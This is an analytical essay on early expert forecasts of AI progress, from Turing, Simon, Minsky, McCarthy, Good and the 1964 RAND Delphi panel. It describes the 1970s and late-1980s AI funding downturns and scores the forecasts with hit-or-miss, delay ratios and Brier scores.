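# Expert AI forecasts before the funding downturns of the 1970s and late 1980s, and what they say about today's timelines

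## The two downturns and how old forecasts can be scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) got its name in 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on it at Dartmouth College. Over the next three decades, researchers, funders and companies made many forecasts, with dates, of what machines would soon do. Money for the field fell twice, in some countries and lines of work around the early 1970s and much more widely from the late 1980s. Such a *downturn*, a period in which money for AI research or products falls sharply, is often called an "AI winter".

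The old forecasts still matter because people use them as evidence about new ones. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often *human-level AI*, a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work people do. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that AI has a history of over-hype and that current timelines are therefore probably too optimistic. Judging whether that follows requires checking what the early forecasters actually said and scoring optimists and sceptics by the same rule.

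### What the forecasters were building

The dominant approach from 1956 to about 1990 was *symbolic AI*, in which programs reason by applying written rules to symbols. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw developed in 1955 and 1956, proved theorems in logic this way. A symbolic program typically searches for a sequence of permitted steps that reaches the goal, using rules of thumb to avoid unpromising sequences. Search is weak on long plans because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. With ten possible steps at each turn, there are a million six-step sequences.

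A *neural network* is a web of simple simulated nerve cells. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are right, so nobody has to write the network's rules. Frank Rosenblatt built early networks, called perceptrons, with money from the US Navy, but the approach then dropped out of mainstream AI. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that a major 1983 textbook dismissed the approach in two sentences. The AI of the 2020s descends from neural networks, so most of the old forecasters were expecting progress from a different technology than the one in use now.

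*Expert systems* were the commercial form of symbolic AI. Each applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules behind it and asked the specialist for a correction. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers into configurations the factory could build. It started with 480 rules, and the company claimed that XCON and a sister system saved it more than $40 million a year.

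### The 1970s: a downturn for whom?

The evidence for a downturn is strong in Britain. In 1973 the Science Research Council, the main sponsor of AI at Edinburgh, published a sceptical review of the field by the mathematician James Lighthill. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's modern records archivist, wrote in *Brain boxes* that funding for basic AI research in the country then "dried up quickly". Howe (2007), who ran Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, described in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* a massive loss of confidence that lasted a decade, with a milder version in the United States.

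*A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that the department had only four academic staff by 1979. Some of the shrinkage was people changing departments. The university had reorganised its AI groups in 1974, after years of quarrels among senior staff. One founder, Donald Michie, got a separate unit, and another, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, left for Sussex. Two more researchers moved to computer science in 1979. The recovery, however, closely followed funding. Staff grew from four to 15 when the government launched its Alvey programme for information technology in 1983.

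In the United States, funding fell at different times for different kinds of AI research. Federal money for machine translation stopped after a critical committee report in 1966. Money for neural networks dwindled after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple networks could not do. Histories disagree about funding from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which was the largest funder of AI. The usual account, which Technology's Stories repeats, is that the agency began to cut AI funding when the pioneers' promises went unmet.

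The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives a different account. DARPA's money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, the three leading university centres, "did not cease or even diminish much", but the agency now wanted interim reports and tangible results, under a 1969 law tying military research to military needs. Robotics did lose funding, as did the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had committed heavily to it. A speech-recognition programme worth $3 million a year also ended after five years without its planned successor. The Council drew mostly on published accounts and interviews, and its tables of federal AI spending begin in 1984, so its conclusion about the 1970s is a judgement rather than a calculation from spending data. Participants also disagreed about how much Lighthill's review mattered in America. The sociologist James Fleck thought it helped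 push DARPA towards mission-oriented work, while the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that "it didn't affect this country".

Haigh went further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), arguing that there was no general slump in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the chief American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years if there had been a slump, it had 3,500. Its membership had grown more than fivefold in nine years, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half. Google's counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also rose through the decade.

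According to Haigh, ARPA only ever gave its large, informally awarded contracts to a few laboratories, so any slowdown hurt those laboratories most. He argues that nearly everyone remembers a winter because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

But membership figures don't measure funding, since a researcher who has just lost a grant can still belong to a society. Haigh calls the figures a first step. Nils Nilsson's history of the field, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives better support for the American half of the argument. Nilsson granted that basic research suffered in the 1970s but held that government and industry together kept overall funding up. He called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", even though the robotics money had run out at SRI, where he worked.

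On this evidence, the standard account of the first downturn is about right for Britain but too broad for the United States. British support fell sharply after 1973, while American funders made several separate cuts between 1966 and 1976. The number of people in the field was growing quickly during this period.

### The late 1980s

The second downturn is much less disputed, and Haigh regards it as the only real AI winter. Private spending fell first. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems and on Lisp machines, costly computers built to run the main AI programming language, but both markets shrank from about 1987 as cheaper workstations arrived and buyers found the systems expensive to maintain. DARPA had launched a large programme called Strategic Computing in 1983. It dropped the programme's flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money towards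 numerical supercomputing.

Government budgets began to fall later than the word "collapse" suggests. According to the National Research Council's tables, federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Within that total, DARPA's spending on basic AI research had already fallen from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. The agency's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI work, fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

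How long the downturn lasted depends on how it is measured. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. He notes that mentions of AI in books had fallen below a third of their peak by 2010, and that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. These are measures of attention and prestige, and they mainly describe the English-speaking world. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

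The two downturns followed different kinds of forecast. Muehlhauser found that talk of human-level AI within a few decades peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercial expert systems. The later downturn, which hurt the market for Lisp machines, is therefore weak evidence about timelines for human-level AI.

A budget cut also doesn't show that a forecast failed. DARPA ended its speech programme in 1976 even though one of its systems, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, at least came close to the original targets and may have beaten them. Funders react to disappointment, politics and competing demands for their money, so a forecast needs to be checked against the event it predicted.

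### Calibration, and why a bare date cannot show it

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives each of 100 events a 70 per cent chance is well calibrated if about 70 of them occur, and overconfident if only 40 do.

A forecast that something will happen "within ten years" does not state a probability. The forecaster might have meant "almost certainly" or "a bit more likely than not". If the ten years pass without the event, the forecast was a serious error under the first meaning, but the miss is unsurprising under the second. Early forecasters seldom said which they meant. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good called one of his forecasts "odds on", which means only that he put the probability above one half. Muehlhauser observes that even a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists apparently did not ask how confident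 they were.

Measuring calibration requires probabilities and many events, and adding forecasters does not add events. If ten researchers all promise the same machine within ten years and it fails to appear, that is still only one event. The researchers also probably read each other's papers, so their forecasts may not be independent.

### Three measures

To see how each measure works, suppose an engineer wrote in 1960 that a machine would read handwritten addresses within ten years, but the first such machine appeared in 1985.

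*Hit or miss* scores a forecast only on whether the event happened by the deadline. The event had not happened by the end of 1970, so the forecast is a miss. This measure works for nearly every dated forecast, but it doesn't distinguish a machine that arrives in 1971 from one that never arrives.

The *delay ratio* is the number of years the event took divided by the number of years forecast. Here it is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the event came exactly when forecast, above 1 means it came late, and below 1 means it came early. The same delay produces a higher ratio for a short forecast than for a long one. An event that comes three years late has a ratio of 4 if the forecast was for one year (4 ÷ 1) and only 1.15 if it was for twenty (23 ÷ 20).

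The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs a probability. For one forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Had the engineer claimed an 80 per cent chance by 1970, the score would be (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A colleague who gave it 20 per cent would score 0.04. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50 per cent to everything always gets 0.25. For a set of forecasts, the score is the average. (Brier's original formula adds up both outcomes and gives numbers twice as large.)

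The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, as well as for calibration. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster gives 90 per cent to the five that happen and 10 per cent to the five that do not. The second forecaster is slightly underconfident, since everything given 90 per cent happened, but scores 0.01 and is far more useful to anyone planning ahead.

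This report uses only the first two measures for old forecasts that give a date but no probability. To calculate a Brier score, the scorer would have to fill in the probability. A miss scores 0.81 if the scorer reads "will" as 90 per cent and 0.25 if the scorer reads it as 50 per cent, so the result would mostly reflect the scorer's guess.

### The rule for outcomes

All outcomes are as of December 2026. The same rule covers optimists and sceptics:

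| Form of the forecast | Hit or miss | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| "X by 1970" | Hit if X happened by the end of 1970, otherwise miss | Delay ratio |
| "No X by 1970" | Hit if 1970 ended without X, otherwise miss | None |
| "X will never happen" | Open until X happens, then a miss | None |
| "An 80 per cent chance of X by 1970" | None | Brier score |
| "X in the visible future" | None, unless the context supplies a date | None |

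A forecast is *unresolved* while its deadline lies ahead and the event has not happened. A sceptic's forecast that an event will never happen has no deadline, so it can only be resolved as wrong.

A forecast can also be definitely wrong while its delay ratio is still growing. If the engineer's machine had not appeared by December 2026, the ratio would be at least 66 ÷ 10 = 6.6, with no upper limit yet. Leaving such cases out of an average makes optimistic forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the average then includes only events that eventually happened.

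Scoring recent forecasts creates the opposite bias. Suppose that in 2020 a group of people forecast that various events would happen in 2035. Any that have happened by 2026 are early, with ratios below 1, and none can be late until after 2035. If we scored only the resolved cases in 2026, the group would look too cautious regardless of how accurate its forecasts were overall.

Old forecasts are hard to score more because of their wording than because of the arithmetic. Some have no usable date. Simon said in 1957 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", and by 1977 McCarthy was giving a range of "five to 500 years". Neither can sensibly be scored as a hit or a miss. Other forecasts have a clear date but an unclear event. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected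 people to keep the jobs in which they held a comparative advantage. The forecaster's own word determines the test, so a forecast that machines will be "capable" of something requires a demonstration, while a forecast that they will be "in use" would require customers. Where two fair readings of a forecast give different results, both results stand.

Some famous forecasts may be misattributed. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky a forecast that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough obvious errors in the article to doubt its reporting. Such a forecast can be counted against the magazine's account, but not confidently against Minsky.

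## What leading researchers said in public, 1950 to 1973

The best-known early forecasts come from Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and I. J. Good. Muehlhauser found nothing in the vast majority of early AI publications about how quickly the field would reach human-level AI, and he thought it possible that sceptical researchers had less reason to write about it. Errors in these six researchers' forecasts therefore don't necessarily show that the field as a whole was wrong.

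### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the original version, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and a man impersonating her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

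In 1950 Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. For the forecast to be right, a machine must therefore fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. That figure was only Turing's guess about the state of the art around 2000, though people sometimes mistakenly quote it as the pass mark for the Turing test. A machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half its games.

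No such machine existed by the end of 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had fooled a third of the judges. But there were only thirty judges, and the boy's age and poor English excused many of the chatbot's mistakes.

Better evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists in San Diego. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public online test in which the best-prompted version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games. They followed it with a controlled experiment on 500 people, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Each interrogator talked for five minutes to one partner, human or machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, real people 67 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s,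 22 per cent.

Those tests were easier than Turing's game, in which the interrogator compares a machine with a person directly. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) restored the comparison. In 1,023 games with students and paid online participants, interrogators exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. GPT-4.5, told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, won 73 per cent of its games. Without that persona, it still met Turing's figure overall, with 36 per cent, but fell short of it against the students, with 28 per cent.

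ELIZA, a 1960s program, won 27 per cent of its games with the online participants. That is within three points of the performance Turing had forecast for 2000, so his threshold was lower than it sounds. But the later models exceeded it by a wide margin. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a longer Turing test in Finnish, with games lasting 30 to 100 minutes.

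If the forecast came true in 2025, the delay ratio is 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5. Using the 2014 contest instead gives 64 ÷ 50, or about 1.3. The forecast missed on either date, because neither 64 nor 75 years is "about fifty years."

Turing also specified a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. One of the models that did well in 2025, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so it would need more than 400 times that capacity even at one binary digit each. If the storage figure is part of the forecast, these experiments don't fulfil the forecast, but the figure is more naturally read as a guess about how much storage a machine would need to do well.

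Turing added that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That was wrong in 2000, and in 2024 Jones and Bergen could still cite objectors, from 1980 to 2020, who held that no test of behaviour can establish intelligence. But Turing labelled both statements as conjectures, and argued that conjectures do no harm as long as readers can tell them from proved facts.

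### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a talk, prepared with Newell, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts, which show the purpose of the talk's famous predictions.

Simon's audience used mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. He told them that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of what executives do is different; an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, he said, is searching for words rather than numbers. Simon argued that heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb as people do, would soon handle such problems too. His evidence was a program that proved theorems,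 one that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played fair checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina. He warned that successful examples were "still very few".

He based four predictions for the next ten years on these programs and the speed of research. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about such programs.

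The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Its deadline was November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. That is 40 years by the calendar years, so the delay ratio is 40 ÷ 10 = 4. (Counting months gives 39.5 years and a ratio of 3.95.)

A defender of Simon could point out that Deep Blue never held the championship title, and that he had made an exception for rules that kept computers out. But the rules were not what stopped computers in 1967. As late as 1974 the best programs had tournament ratings of about 1750, and master level started at 2200. At least one listener saw the problem immediately. A contemporary whom Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes had read the articles on the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". (The same person remembers the talk as having taken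 place in 1956, a common slip.)

The theorem prediction also failed by 1967, but its delay ratio depends on two phrases. "Important" excludes minor results, and "discover and prove" seems to require that the machine find the argument itself rather than do the arithmetic for a human's plan. Several results have some claim to be the first:

| Result | Year | The machine's part | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
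| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Checked a long list of cases that people had set up | 1.9 |
| No finite projective plane of order 10 exists | 1989 | Carried out a search that people had designed | 3.2 |
| Robbins conjecture in algebra | 1996 | Found the proof by itself | 3.9 |
| Fast algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT | 2026 | Found the core of the algorithm by itself | 6.9 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | Found much of the proof, with a mathematician guiding the approach | 6.9 |

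According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The theorem was certainly important, but people had conjectured it in the 1850s, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the proof. Clement Lam's result on projective planes took 3,000 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer over two years. In a 1989 newsgroup post, *Computers in mathematical proofs*, henry noted that nobody could hope to check Lam's result by hand, whereas the four-colour proof was checkable in principle. The computer was therefore indispensable to Lam's result, but the idea did not come from it. A program did produce the Robbins proof itself, though few mathematicians outside the subject would have noticed if the proof had never been found.

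The results of 2026 are much stronger candidates. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found the core of the method with no human input. An algorithm this fast refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed, as Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, is more famous, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified its proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That proof fits Simon's words slightly less well, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the approach until the model "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The ratio is therefore 6.9 on the strict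 reading, 3.9 if a machine-found proof of a lesser theorem is enough, and 1.9 if any indispensable computation counts.

The music prediction is harder to settle, because Simon didn't say which critics had to accept the music, or how many. He mentioned that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music "aesthetically interesting", so he may have thought the goal was close. The programs usually proposed as meeting it are those of the composer David Cope, which by the 1990s imitated Bach and others well enough to impress some listeners. If the prediction came true in that decade, the ratio of actual to predicted time is roughly 3.3 to 4.2.

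Computer models became an ordinary tool in psychology, but most theories did not take that form. A generous reader could count the many theories that describe memory as storage and retrieval as "qualitative statements" about programs, but they were not a majority by 1967.

### Any work a man can do

Simon's other famous forecast comes from a 1960 essay answering an editor's question about whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote that sentence without the surrounding passage on comparative advantage. Muehlhauser put it back in context and concluded that it isn't so clear Simon was predicting human-level AI.

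*Comparative advantage* is an economist's term for being relatively better at something. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person and gardening twice as fast. The machine is better at both, but its owner gets more done by having the machine do the bookkeeping and the person do the gardening. Simon expected people to keep the jobs that involve rough terrain, flexible handling of objects or dealing with others face to face.

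Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay "hold up remarkably well", unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI. Langlois has a good case on where people would keep their edge, because in 1980 and for long afterwards, machines were much better at routine calculation than at walking across a building site.

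But the context is a weaker defense of Simon's forecast than it first seems. The garden example works even though the machine outperforms the person at everything, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. Simon himself separated the two forecasts, introducing one with "Technologically" and the other with "Economically". The technological forecast, that machines would have very broad abilities, failed.

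Other remarks from the same year were similarly bold. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simon as expecting the technical ability to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Simon also thought that machines would duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling capabilities "within the next decade".

No machine could do all the work of a nurse or a plumber in 1980, and none can in December 2026. The "any work" forecast allowed 20 years and 66 have passed, so its delay ratio is at least 66 ÷ 20 = 3.3. The remark about problem-solving allowed 10 years, until 1970. Its ratio is 66 ÷ 10 = 6.6 if the systems of 2026 can do what it predicted, and higher if they can't.

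Simon's economic forecast was wrong about the mix of jobs, an error that Langlois's verdict does not cover. According to Haigh, Simon expected automation to leave more of the workforce as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer as scientists and executives. In the United States, the share of professionals and managers grew instead.

### Minsky, and a quotation he denied

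In his early public statements, Minsky was bold about what machines might achieve but vague about when. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but this cannot count as a failed forecast because he said only that it might happen. In a discussion the same year, he doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but still thought it possible. He apparently thought that the main thing missing was the right program. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

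In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that he was convinced that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain "outside the machine's realm", and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then machines had only just beaten the world chess champion and could not hold a conversation, so the forecast clearly missed. Some readers will say that the systems of 2026 fulfil it. If so, it took 59 years, and the delay ratio is 2.0 (59 ÷ 30) to 2.4 (59 ÷ 25). If not, those figures are minimums.

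The forecast most often quoted against Minsky appeared in *Life* in November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In it, Minsky predicts that within three to eight years there will be a machine that can read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that within months of being built its powers will be "incalculable". Darrach added that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful and commonly said they would need 15 years.

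Minsky immediately denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said it was "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the direct quotations in Darrach's article were imaginary or out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team was busy changing computers and had never demonstrated anything for him. The article misspells the robot's name, calls Turing "Ronald", and credits Shakey with being able to explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

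This is good evidence against the reporter, though it doesn't prove that Minsky said nothing of the kind. Minsky recalled that around 1970 he shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. The best contemporary check is Minsky's 1967 book, which said "within a generation". He would have had to cut that estimate to about a quarter in three years, and the field had no success in that time that would explain the change. His denial is more likely true than not, so the three-to-eight-year forecast should not count against him.

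### McCarthy's decade and his five centuries

No dated forecast of human-level AI from McCarthy himself seems to survive from the 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started his AI group at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called a "then-plausible" goal. Moravec was recalling someone else's goal 25 years later, and people sometimes set goals they don't expect to meet. Still, McCarthy said in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", so he had probably been about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky.

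By 1974 John McCarthy was saying that nobody could estimate when a program would reach human-level intelligence, because the field first needed conceptual breakthroughs. In 1977 he told a reporter that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought this would take "five to 500 years". The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had used the same upper figure in 1960. He guessed that people would work in partnership with computers for 15 years before machines could think alone, but said the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

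McCarthy's range runs from 1982 to 2477. He was right to allow for a long wait, but almost nothing could have refuted a range that wide. Without knowing how he distributed probability across it, we can't tell how likely he thought 1990 was.

### Good, who gave ranges and revised them

The forecasts of the mathematician I. J. Good are the best test of whether more careful forecasting would have helped, because he stated his uncertainty and returned to the question several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if somebody built such a brain within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

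He gave reasons on both sides. The human cortex has an enormous number of nerve cells, and a chimpanzee has almost as many but is much less clever. On the other hand, electronic parts might be a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years, evolution is more wasteful than deliberate design, and ordinary computers had already simulated some intelligent behaviour.

Since nothing of the kind appeared by 1989, the forecast can no longer come true. Either somebody builds the brain before 2059, in which case the range was wrong, or nobody does and the condition fails. The size of the error depends on how sure Good was of his range. Suppose, generously, that he meant it as one standard deviation either way on a scale of ratios, so that he gave about two chances in three to the years 1972 to 1989. If the systems of December 2026 count as a really useful artificial brain, the wait was 67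 years, or 3.35 times his central guess. Then

ln(3.35) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 3.0

which puts the outcome three standard deviations out. A bell curve gives about one chance in 700 to a wait that long or longer. His range was far too narrow.

In 1962 he guessed that the date would be 1978. He argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but going from there to "the baby Newton" would cost only a little extra, and an educated machine Newton could then design its own successor. He gave a price range of about $50 million to $5 billion, but no range for the date.

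Good's 1965 *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* was more cautious. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his Brier score is above the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast would have earned, slightly if he meant 55 per cent and far above it if he meant 90. He also made a passing forecast about hardware that is easier to check, writing that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. Commercial processors reached that speed only in 2000, which took 35 years instead of 15, a delay ratio of 2.3.

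Good was decades out on the date, but he predicted the method far better. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy all favoured symbolic AI, whereas Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and to be highly skilled with language. That is a fair description of the most capable systems of the 2020s.

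In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good gave a new date for the machine, which Muehlhauser quotes as "c. 1994 ± 10". That range ended in 2004, so this forecast also missed. In 1959 his central date had been 1979, so over eleven years his expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24. The new date also fell outside his original range, which should have warned him that his ranges were too narrow, but he widened the range only from about 17 years to 20.

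### The scores

Many of the forecasts depend on each other, so counting each miss separately would overstate the evidence. Simon and Newell's four predictions came from one argument in one talk, and Good's dates are successive versions of one forecast. In the table, "at least" marks events that had not clearly happened by December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
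| Turing 1950: machines fool interrogators 30 per cent of the time | About 2000 | Miss | 1.5 (1.3 if the 2014 contest counts) |
| Turing 1950: nobody objects to talk of machines thinking | 2000 | Miss | None; no agreed measure |
| Simon and Newell 1957: computer is chess champion | 1967 | Miss | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell 1957: computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Miss | 6.9 (1.9 or 3.9 on looser readings) |
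| Simon and Newell 1957: critics accept computer music | 1967 | Miss | About 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Simon and Newell 1957: most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Miss | None; no agreed measure |
| Simon 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Miss | At least 3.3 |
| Simon 1960: machines can replace people in every function in organisations | Before 1985 | Miss | At least 2.6 |
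| Simon 1960: machines duplicate the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | Miss | At least 6.6 |
| Simon 1960: people keep their advantage in rough manual and face-to-face work | 1980 | Hit | None |
| Minsky 1961: machines "may" surpass us in our lifetime | None usable | None | None |
| Minsky 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | 1992 to 1997 | Miss | At least 2.0 to 2.4 |
| *Life* 1970, attributed to Minsky: average human intelligence | 1978 | Miss for the magazine; Minsky denied it | At least 7.0 |
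| McCarthy 1963, as Moravec recalled it: fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Missed goal, not a forecast | At least 6.3 |
| McCarthy 1977: "five to 500 years" | 2477 | None | None |
| Good 1959: really useful artificial brain, if within 100 years | 1989 | Miss, or void if none by 2059 | At least 3.4 |
| Good 1962: machines that design better machines | 1978 | Miss | At least 4.0 |
| Good 1965: ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" | 2000 | Brier score above 0.25 | None |
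| Good 1965: a billion pulses per second | 1980 | Miss | 2.3 |
| Good 1970: ultraintelligent machine around 1994 | 2004 | Miss | At least 2.3 |

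## Expert surveys and panels, 1963 to 1974

Between 1963 and 1974, three projects put the same questions to groups of experts and published the combined answers. The groups were small, but their answers are better evidence of what a typical researcher expected than famous forecasts are. People choose to make those forecasts, and journalists and historians then choose which to repeat.

### The RAND study

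The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force, ran the first of these projects in 1963 and 1964. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each was a *Delphi study*, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The aim was to pool opinions without a meeting, where people may defer to a persuasive speaker or refuse to abandon a view they have stated in public.

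The study had four rounds, about two months apart. In the first, panel members suggested developments that might happen within fifty years. In the second, they received the collected list and divided 100 points of probability for each item among several future periods. Gordon and Helmer calculated from these answers the year by which each person gave the event an even chance. The middle year was the panel's median, and the quartiles marked off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, for example, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. In the third round, members saw the majority view, and those who disagreed gave their reasons. In the fourth, members saw those reasons and gave new dates.

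The automation panel's best-known item began as a question about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, and a quarter or more of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced it with a question about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995. A minority expected such a machine within twenty years because they thought general pattern recognition would be solved by then. In the last questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer shared this argument with the panel and explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer printed questions. The median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

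Most of the panel's shift from "never" to 1990 came with a much easier question, not from panelists changing their minds. The 1990 date is also not a forecast of human-level AI, since a machine could do very well on IQ tests and still be unable to run an office.

### Scoring the automation panel

Gordon and Helmer plotted the automation panel's medians on a chart but gave only some as numbers. The chart lists developments by date, so the stated dates bracket the others. Legal search and translation, for example, come after air traffic control (1974) and before automatic decision-making by managers (1979). The table covers ten developments that are definite enough to date. Its delay ratios are measured from 1964 and use the midpoint of each bracket.

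| Development | Median forecast | When it happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers track all aircraft for air traffic control | 1974 | 1975, at the US centres that handle long-distance flights | 1.1 |
| Stores link directly to banks | 1974 to 1979 | 1974, in Nebraska supermarkets | 0.8 |
| Automatic libraries find and copy documents | 1974 to 1979 | 1997, with the journal archive JSTOR | 2.6 |
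| Automated search of legal information | 1974 to 1979 | 1973, with the Lexis service | 0.7 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | 2016, when Google Translate adopted neural networks | 4.2 |
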